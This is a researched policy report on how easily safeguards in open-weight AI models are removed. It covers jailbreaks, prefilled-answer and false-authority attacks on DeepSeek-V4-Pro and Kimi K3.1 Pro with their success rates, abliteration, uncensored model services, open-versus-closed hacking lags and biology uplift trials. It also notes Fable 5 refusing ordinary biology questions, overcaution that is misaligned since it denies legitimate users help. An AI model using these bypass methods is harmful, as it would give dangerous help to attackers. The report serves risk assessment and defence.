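Dombrowski and colleagues studied Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap was wider in larger models. This is probably because larger models know more, while their refusals are about as easy to remove as those of smaller models.

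To measure compliance, the researchers had a language model write 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, because existing tests dealt mostly with common crimes. They would have preferred to check the answers to such questions directly, but publishing expert answers about weapons would be dangerous, so they used the multiple-choice test instead.

This makes the measure rough. If each question has four options, a model with no relevant knowledge still gets about 25% right by guessing, so its effective dangerous capability could reach 25% once it complied with everything. The gap can also mislead on its own, because a capable model that never refused would have no refusals to remove and so a gap of zero. The capability after refusals are removed is more useful for judging a release.

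Dombrowski and colleagues searched the published reports of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, three of the main developers of open-weight models, and found no sign that any of them had measured a model's dangerous abilities after removing its safeguards.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

FAR.AI's tests of two leading open-weight models suggest that a model's large size does not make its refusals last longer. Retraining a very large model takes more hardware than most people have, but FAR.AI's attacks did not have to change the parameters.

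In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, reported on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which they reached through DeepSeek's own service. The model blocked every harmful request they made plainly. They then tried three attacks:

| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An old jailbreak, already public | about 15 minutes | 100% |
| A false claim of special authority | about 45 minutes | 99.6% |
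| Control over the start of the answer | about 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The jailbreak succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time on every topic tested, including biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

The attack that took the least time worked best. Someone had posted it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. DeepSeek had evidently not trained the new model to resist a jailbreak that anyone could find. These results show how little DeepSeek had invested in its safeguards as well as how fragile refusals are. All three attacks went through the company's own service, where it could have added classifiers like those on Claude or GPT.

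DeepSeek can still block these attacks on its own service, but Struppek and colleagues point out that the attacks will keep working indefinitely on downloaded copies.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a newer model with about 3 trillion parameters. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when the researchers asked directly. When they wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time, it complied with up to 99.4%.

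This is close to what Qi and colleagues' explanation predicts. Kimi's refusals stop almost all harmful requests when people simply ask, but as few as 0.6% when someone uses this text.

A hosting company could prevent this attack by not letting users write the start of an answer. Moonshot could also train the model to start refusing partway through a harmful answer, as Qi and colleagues did with a much smaller model. Neither measure would be enough for a downloaded copy, because its owner controls all the text and can retrain the model to stop refusing.

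### Training refusals to resist tampering

Several research teams have tried to make refusals harder to remove. In one approach, developers repeatedly simulate an attempt to train the refusals away, then adjust the model's parameters so that the attempt fails. Another approach disrupts the internal activity that leads to harmful answers, so that the model has trouble producing anything useful even if someone gets past its refusal.

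Five of the 21 models in Hossain and colleagues' study had defences of this kind, and all five still scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. TAR, which uses simulated attacks, had the strongest result. It lowered the worst harm score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to about 18%. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and the rest came from answers in the wrong format. Few people would accept such a large drop in performance for that much protection.

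The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three models, creating 21 more defended versions to attack. Four of the defences barely changed the average harm score of the two models that already had trained refusals. Two others cut the Llama models' scores on MMLU-Pro from around 40% to below 10%, and the harmful answers mostly came back anyway.

Some of these teams had designed their defences for weaker attacks, so Hossain and colleagues also tested two of the defences against a short training run with only a small share of harmful examples. With the best settings they found, one defence cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every version scored 0.82 or higher.

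A defence that resists only weak attacks might still protect a company that retrains a model on data containing a few unnoticed harmful examples. It would not stop someone who is trying to remove the refusals and can train for longer.

A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that developers often claimed their defences could withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but the best lasted several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Part of the reason is that attackers can try many settings after the defender has chosen a defence and released the model. Dombrowski and colleagues note that small changes in those settings have defeated defences that were supposed to resist tampering.

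All of these methods try to protect the refusal while leaving most of the dangerous knowledge in the model. An attacker only needs to make the model willing to answer, and doesn't have to teach it anything about weapons or supply information in the prompt.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea that a model can't reveal what it never learned. They filtered text about biological threats out of the training data, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and found no loss in unrelated abilities.

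The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, roughly as much text as 2,000 long books. By their measurements, filtering held up more than ten times better than earlier defences that developers add after the main training.

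A few dozen examples can teach a model to stop refusing, because the model already has the knowledge. By contrast, restoring missing knowledge requires someone to collect a great deal of specialised text and pay for a long training run. A well-funded group with expert members might do that, but someone acting alone probably wouldn't. Hossain and colleagues did not test this kind of defence, so their results are not evidence against it.

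Supplying the knowledge in the prompt is much easier. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could use dangerous information when they were given it, for example through a search tool. The models had missed certain facts in training, but they could still read a technical document and answer questions about it.

The remaining protection depends on whether the user can find the right documents. Someone who already has a complete and correct procedure can easily get past the filtering, but also needs the model less. Users who don't know what to look for get less help than an unfiltered model would give them. Filtering may also limit the model's help with problems that no document covers, such as working out why an experiment failed, but the model could often reason about those from ordinary biology, which the filter leaves in.

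Developers have to filter training data before the model learns from it, and retraining a large model from scratch is extremely expensive. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability late can therefore use only the weaker methods.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Hacking is harder to filter out because it depends on coding skill as well as particular facts. Moonshot has tried to do so with a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related data from the model's training while keeping its general coding skills. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

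According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company attributed this to security-related text in the later training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both before the open release.

Moonshot then measured the effect with a test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program's code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run commands of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of two other models for comparison:

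| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the hacking data left in | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without it, K3.1 Pro would have outscored DeepSeek's model on this test, so Moonshot can fairly say that it held back from setting a record for open-weight models.

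But the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. The new training raised the score by 57.2 points with the hacking data and 47.7 without it, so more than four-fifths of the improvement remained. The filter may have missed a lot of relevant material, but learning to program well seems likelier to explain most of the remaining improvement, since finding a flaw and repairing one require much of the same understanding. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so filtering the new training data could not remove what K3 had already learned.

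In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro retained enough hacking ability to match Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model, on three simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. A joint British and American evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, had placed the earlier Kimi K3 well below the best hosted models at hacking.

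Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro is still less capable than closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months, and that open models help defenders inspect old software that seldom gets a security review. This does help defenders, but the comparison with closed models covers only ability, not the safeguards that a private copy of K3.1 Pro lacks.

Further training could probably restore the missing ability. The same model solved 90.5% of the tasks with the hacking data left in, and material about known software flaws is easy to find. The main obstacle is the cost of retraining a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A user might recover part of the difference more cheaply by putting security research in the prompt or allowing more than three attempts. Moonshot's figures don't measure how much either would help, but there are only 9.5 points to recover.

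### Worst-case training before release

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed that someone would remove gpt-oss's refusals and try to make it more dangerous, so they did this themselves before deciding whether to release it.

OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks related to creating a biological threat, with access to web browsing. For hacking, they trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. The altered model still fell short of o3 and added little to what other open-weight models could do, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

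This test doesn't make the model any harder to misuse, but it measures how much harm someone could do after removing the refusals, which tests of refusals don't. It also covers both ways of restoring missing ability, at least in biology, because the model received extra training and could look up information as it worked. Moonshot's 81% describes K3.1 Pro only as released, but a determined user could train it further.

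The result shows only what OpenAI could get out of gpt-oss in 2025. OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than almost any group that might misuse the model, so its attempt was probably stronger than most attackers could have managed then. But the parameters will stay available while training methods improve and newer models write better training data, so a later attacker could get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. A developer could repeat the test every year, but a bad result would come too late to withdraw the model.

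OpenAI also had the advantage that the altered gpt-oss tested below the company's danger threshold. If the model had exceeded that threshold, better refusals would not have solved the problem, because the test already assumed that someone would remove them. OpenAI would have had to keep the weights private or train a less capable model.

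## How close are uncensored models to the best hosted ones, and who uses them?

When a hosted model refuses a user, they can turn to an uncensored model. Uncensored models are open-weight models that someone has altered, or trained from the start, to rarely refuse. The formula for harm averted includes this possibility in s, the chance of substitution. Anyone can download thousands of uncensored models for free, but most are small. The best open-weight models are far more capable, and in hacking they have recently matched leading closed models about four to seven months after the closed models' release.

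### Counting the models

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, for text models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" or "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories (pages for downloading models), less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models on the site.

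The number of uncensored models began to grow in mid-2023, grew fastest in the second half of 2024, and seems to have grown more slowly in 2025. People mostly alter whichever models are popular. About half of the repositories held versions of Meta's Llama, but the share built on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for uncensored models whose names don't identify them as uncensored. Their program traced which models and datasets each model was built from. If someone trained a model on a dataset of harmful answers, for example, the model is probably uncensored even if its page doesn't mention this. Starting from 1,218 known uncensored models and an equal number with safety training, the program classified about 17,000 models and labelled 11,598 of them uncensored.

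Both counts overstate how many different models there are. About three-quarters of the models Lin and colleagues found were compressed copies of others, made to run on cheaper hardware. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which would pick up some models made for games and fiction.

Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. This figure can't simply be added to Sokhansanj's, which already included abliterated models. Free software can now abliterate a model automatically in a few minutes.

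Hugging Face could probably remove much of the supply of uncensored models by acting against a few accounts, since 20 of the 1,303 accounts in Sokhansanj's study were responsible for 86% of the downloads. But Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on other hosting sites too, so removing those models from one site would not make them unavailable.

### Do they really comply?

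Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones on 50 requests, nearly all written plainly, without any jailbreak. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Another AI model graded the answers. In a check of 300 answers, its verdict on whether an answer complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time.

The 19.2% figure overstates how willing the unaltered models were to help with crime, because some of the requests concerned political content or misinformation. For requests for harmful instructions, such as scripts for tricking people out of their passwords, compliance rose from almost zero in the unaltered models to more than 75% in the altered ones.

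Larger models were not consistently more compliant, and one of the six most compliant had only about 14 billion parameters. Only about 3% of the altered models' answers were errors or nonsense, but the test did not measure whether the other answers would have worked. For example, a small model can agree to write a computer virus but write one that doesn't work.

### Downloads, users and harm

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models, but had no figures for about a tenth of the repositories. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

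Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people these downloads represent. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time, while a website can download it once and serve thousands of customers. There could therefore be far fewer users than downloads, or conceivably more.

The download figures in Lin and colleagues' study are even harder to interpret. Their average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million, but ten models account for 85 million of those. Most of the ten are general-purpose models such as Mistral-7B, which were released without safeguards. Many people probably downloaded them just to get a small, free model to build on.

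Even an accurate count of users would not show how much harm they do. Uncensored models usually run on private computers, where nobody else can see the conversations, so the evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended abliteration software to someone planning scam calls. These cases show that some people with bad intentions want such models, but not that the models let them do anything they couldn't have done otherwise.

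There are also good reasons to use a model that doesn't refuse. Security researchers need working attacks to test their defences, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Lin and colleagues found 390 uncensored models whose developers advertised them for medicine or anatomy, where ordinary models may refuse legitimate questions. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops abliteration software, objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone else may ask. His objection has some force, because Fable 5 blocked many ordinary biology questions at launch, but it is weaker for requests that are dangerous whoever sends them.

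### Services built on uncensored models

Lin and colleagues also looked for businesses that use these models. They began with 853 websites that advertised uncensored AI and narrowed them to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. By examining settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic, they identified the models behind 65 of the sites. Of these, 52 used uncensored open-weight models:

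| Service offered | Websites |
|---|---|
| Erotic role-play | 37 |
| General uncensored chat | 15 |
| Hacking and malicious code | 10 |
| Erotic stories | 8 |

Some websites offered more than one service. Erotic services dominate partly because the researchers included every site listed in two directories of erotic chatbots. Lin and colleagues count all erotic role-play as malicious, although much of it involves only adults and is legal in many countries.

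One of the larger services, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. It gave its uncensored models new names, which hid where they came from. Some users wrote role-play scenarios involving child sexual abuse. Muah.AI prohibited these and began removing them, but users found ways to disguise new ones.

There is much less evidence from criminal forums, but it is more direct. Lin and colleagues searched three forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. About 20 advertised services such as WormGPT, which its sellers said ran on GPT-J-6B, a small model that had been on Hugging Face since 2022. In the rest, experienced users explained how to set up a private alternative, so beginners may not need much technical skill. The search would have missed any seller who didn't name the underlying model.

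By contrast, most of the 229 open-source applications that Lin and colleagues found on the code-sharing site GitHub had harmless purposes. The researchers classed 14 as malicious, all for role-play or storytelling with sexual or otherwise offensive content, including one that imitates Hitler.

About 71% of the 52 websites offered models with safeguards as well as uncensored ones, and Muah.AI reserved GPT-4 and other stronger models for customers who paid more. Those customers evidently valued ability enough to pay for a model that might refuse them, so the uncensored models of the time were only a partial substitute for stronger ones. An offender can also use uncensored and safeguarded models together. Sokhansanj cites a team that wrote basic ransomware with an uncensored model, then improved it with a more capable model that had safeguards.

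### Four to seven months behind

Most uncensored models are small, but anyone can also remove the refusals from the largest open-weight models. A provider's safeguards can therefore restrict access to a new ability of the best closed models only until the largest open-weight models match it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures this gap for hacking. AISI gives an open-weight model a set of tasks, finds the earlier leading closed model that did about equally well, and compares their release dates:

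**lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the closed model it matches**

AISI used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a code. The easiest suit a technically minded beginner, and the hardest suit someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. The second, longer test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Breaking all the way through it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours.

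| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | none; worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The gap had narrowed. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it was 6 to 10 months.

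The longer lag on The Last Ones may mean that open-weight models are worse at sustaining a plan than at individual tasks. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that such models can look strong but cope less well with unfamiliar problems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but AISI's results fit his suspicion. AISI treats the evidence from simulated networks as weaker because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it didn't know how to hack the next machine or because it lost track of the plan.

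AISI's method also can't show when open-weight models will match today's closed models. It shows only that open-weight models in mid-2026 were about as good as closed models from several months earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever measured, and in July nobody knew how soon an open-weight model would match them.

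### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that month, was still well short of those models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it with AISI. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. CAISI and AISI turned off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores.

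| | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run code of the attacker's choice | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the 76% as an average for unnamed US models. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, which accounts for all of Kimi K3's score because the model never reached the most serious stage of an attack.

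Kimi K3's average on The Last Ones understates how dangerous it was, however, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of completing the attack at least once. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so retrying would be riskier against a real company.

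Kimi K3's safeguards let it attempt all of this work. Its score therefore measures an ability that people could use, while the American models' scores measure an ability that their companies' safeguards were supposed to block.

Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, even though Moonshot had removed some hacking data from its training. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they show that the two models are roughly equal. Neither model broke into AISI's hardest network, though GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2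 Astra both had.

Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, a lag of about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". The advances that looked so large in April did not lengthen closed models' lead. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models during 2027.

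Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or alter it. But FAR.AI had found that the same model refused almost every harmful request when asked directly. One likely reason is that hacking a test network resembles legitimate security work, while FAR.AI's requests were openly harmful. For much hacking, then, a user who has been refused may not need an uncensored model, only an open-weight one that doesn't refuse the task.

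### The gap in biology

AISI warns that its estimates apply only to hacking. There is much less evidence on biology. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI made deliberately dangerous still fell short of o3. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss that August, which suggests that gpt-oss lagged by more than three and a half months. But the comparison is over a year old and doesn't show when any open-weight model caught up.

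Uncensored models could lag further behind the best hosted ones in biology than in hacking, because developers can leave specialised biological knowledge out of training more effectively than they can remove hacking skills. That would help only if the developers of the strongest open-weight models did it. FAR.AI's jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered almost all requests about biological weapons and kept nearly all its general ability in biology, so there is little reason to assume that refusals or missing knowledge would limit such models.

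### How long a refusal protects

When a new closed model gains a dangerous ability, refusing to provide it can prevent misuse even if open-weight models will eventually have the same ability. The protection lasts for a limited time:

**protected time = L + D**

L is the time until someone publishes an open-weight model that is equally good at the task. D is any further delay while a particular person gets the hardware, skill or hosting company they need to use that model without being refused. For hacking at the level of Mythos 5, L was about five months. For the flaws described in Amazon's report on Fable 5, L was zero, because an open-weight model could already find them too.

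In practice, substitution rises gradually, and some people never switch. Imagine that safeguards turn away 100 people a month who want a new ability and can't bypass the refusal. Before an open-weight model catches up, 10% of them find equivalent help elsewhere, and afterwards 90% do. These are the results over the first two years:

| Time until an open-weight model catches up | People who never get equivalent help, out of 2,400 |
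|---|---|
| 4 months | 560 |
| 6 months | 720 |
| 12 months | 1,200 |
| Longer than two years | 2,160 |

In this example, with a six-month lag, the safeguards stop 30% of the people over two years, compared with 90% if no open-weight model caught up. Most of the protection comes early. The safeguards stop 90 people in the fourth month but only 10 in the twentieth.

This count leaves out what defenders can do during the lag. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when organisations with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good models without safeguards. If they succeed, attackers can do less damage once they have those models. In the formula for harm averted, the lag keeps s low for a while, and preparation lowers h, the harm that the help would add.

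The value of those months depends on who can use them. A large company with access to Mythos 5 might repair most of its important software in five months, while a small hospital may still be running old programs years later. Safeguards waste some of the time they were meant to provide if they block the hospital's security staff as well as attackers. Preparation is probably harder in biology, where a few months may not be enough to develop a vaccine, let alone produce and distribute it.

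Each more capable closed model restarts the period of protection. Refusals therefore mainly restrict access to abilities that closed models have gained in the past several months, which are also likely to be the most dangerous. The lag matters even if it never grows, because a five-month lead in 2026 keeps much more serious hacking abilities behind refusals than a ten-month lead did in 2025.

### Does the hardware slow anyone down?

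The size of the best open-weight models could lengthen D. The memory needed just to hold a model is

**gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8**

Compression reduces the number of bits and usually lowers quality. The most common uncensored model in Sokhansanj's study had 8.1 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Clark.

| | At 16 bits per parameter | Compressed to 4 bits |
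|---|---|---|
| Typical uncensored model | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

The typical uncensored model fits on a good gaming graphics card, which has 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 would fill almost 60 of the 24-gigabyte cards, even when compressed. Michigan Public quotes the head of a security company as saying that anyone with a $400 laptop can now remove a model's refusals, but this can only be true of small models.

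Few people need to own the hardware, though. Hosting companies run large open-weight models and charge for each use, so getting access to the hardware takes almost no time and very little money. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices in July 2026, a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek's model also got less far, so it was not the best value for every attacker. According to Martin, each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

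A company that hosts open-weight models can watch for misuse and ban customers. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that start-ups depend on cheap open-weight models, so monitoring by hosts would affect them less than banning the models. But a host has to choose to monitor, and an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

Hosts have generally been reluctant to offer uncensored models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many hosting companies. Hosts' reluctance helps against requests that an unaltered model would refuse, such as openly asking for a biological weapon. It does little against hacking, since the unaltered Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks.

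Someone who wants a large model with its refusals removed can instead rent computers and install an altered copy. The rental company knows that the customer is using a lot of computing power, but it may not be able to see the conversations. Running a model this way takes more money and skill than using a chatbot, and setting up one with trillions of parameters is much harder than running a small one at home.

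Hardware therefore mainly hinders people who want both the best open-weight model and complete privacy. A person acting alone can run a small uncensored model that nobody else can monitor, or use a very capable model through a company that might notice misuse. A well-funded group can buy enough hardware to run the best model privately. This partly supports the argument by Z.AI and its co-authors that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But their argument doesn't hold for hacking through a host that doesn't monitor its users, because a successful attack costs $42.

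## Is the harmful information already a search away?

Someone who can't get help from any AI model can still use a search engine. In the formula for harm averted, this affects h, the harm a model's help would add to what the person could do without it. If a search gives them everything the model would have, h is zero, and refusing prevents no harm even if they never find a jailbreak or an uncensored model.

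The objection has considerable merit. Models learned most of what they know from public text, so a dangerous fact that a model can state is usually in some paper, manual or forum post too. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) cites experts, including Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, who point out that would-be attackers can fairly easily find information about bombs and 3D-printed guns without AI. Even Adam Hadley, who runs a counter-terrorism nonprofit and wants stronger safeguards, concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information. If refusals withhold only what is in a library, they inconvenience biologists and security staff without preventing misuse.

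Hadley replies that models let people get much further, much faster, and that a bomb-making coach is more worrying than a bomb-making manual. That is plausible, but researchers have to measure how much a coach helps.

### Finding a fact and using it

Someone restoring an old motorcycle that won't start can find repair manuals with a search in under a minute. They still have to choose the manual that fits the bike, combine its wiring diagram with a forum post about a replacement part, notice that another post is wrong, and then do the repair.

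A search engine mostly helps a motorcycle owner at the start of a repair. A model can help with much of the rest, because the owner can describe the problem, upload a photo and ask why the last attempt failed. The model can't do the physical work, and an owner who knows nothing about motorcycles may not notice when its advice is wrong.

The objection that harmful information is already a search away is strongest when the information is a single fact that is easy to recognise and use. It is weaker for a long project with dozens of decisions. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of capability has historically held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has. If so, many people who wanted to cause mass harm failed or gave up even though much of the information was public.

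Part of what they lacked may have been tacit skill, which people learn by watching and practising and find hard to put into words. For example, a cell biologist can often see at a glance that a dish of cells is unhealthy. People can't learn that skill just by reading search results or a chatbot's answers.

### The first trials found little

In 2024, OpenAI asked 100 participants to answer questions about creating a biological threat. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 made answers at most slightly more accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. RAND, a research organisation, had teams plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without an AI model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews both studies alongside newer ones.

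These results are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4. OpenAI gave the experts in its study a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions, while RAND's teams used models that sometimes refused to help. RAND's result may therefore be partly due to those refusals.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether models help people do the physical work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half were studying biology or a related science. Active Site randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

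*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes five tasks, done with safe materials, that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to produce, but participants had to find their own procedures and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

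The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last column below shows the success rate of the group with models divided by that of the group without. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The brackets contain the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the data.

| Task | Internet alone | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
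|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with models than without. The P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time.

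The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells, where the group with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). This suggests a benefit, but the researchers compared several tasks and did not adjust for the greater chance of finding a difference by luck.

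The companies' safety classifiers were off during the trial, so the results are evidence about h, the value of the help itself, but not about whether safeguards would have blocked it. With the classifiers on, the group with models could have done at most as well as it did.

### Why nine successes settle so little

Only nine people finished all three core tasks, four with models and five without. If two more people with models had finished, that group's success rate would have been 7.8% and the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. Models would then have appeared to help rather than hinder, and a difference of two people could be due to luck.

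A standard approximation shows where the uncertainty comes from. If a of n people succeed in one group and b of m in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

**√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)**

Here the standard error of the log ratio is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or about 0.65. Nearly all of it comes from the 1/4 and the 1/5, which depend on how many people succeeded. The number who took part has little direct effect. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the result on the log scale gives ratios from about 0.22 to 2.83, close to the interval Hong and colleagues calculated with a more exact method. With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, the interval would have run from 0.53 to 1.18, which would have ruled out even a modest benefit.

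The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would finish with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. In a separate survey, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

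The trial is still good evidence against the very large effects that some experts expected. Its confidence interval for the core tasks runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. But even a few points could matter a great deal if the harm were a pandemic. If 1,000 people attempted the work, a 5-point increase would mean 50 more successes.

Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same people go through successive steps, so a few strong participants raise the figures for many of them. The researchers also chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished. A modest benefit seems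 more likely than none, but the trial does not establish one.

### Large gains on written tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied work done entirely on computers in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and got a very different result. They gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and programming tasks from eight sets, with time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English and film, answered written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one task, either with models or with only the internet.

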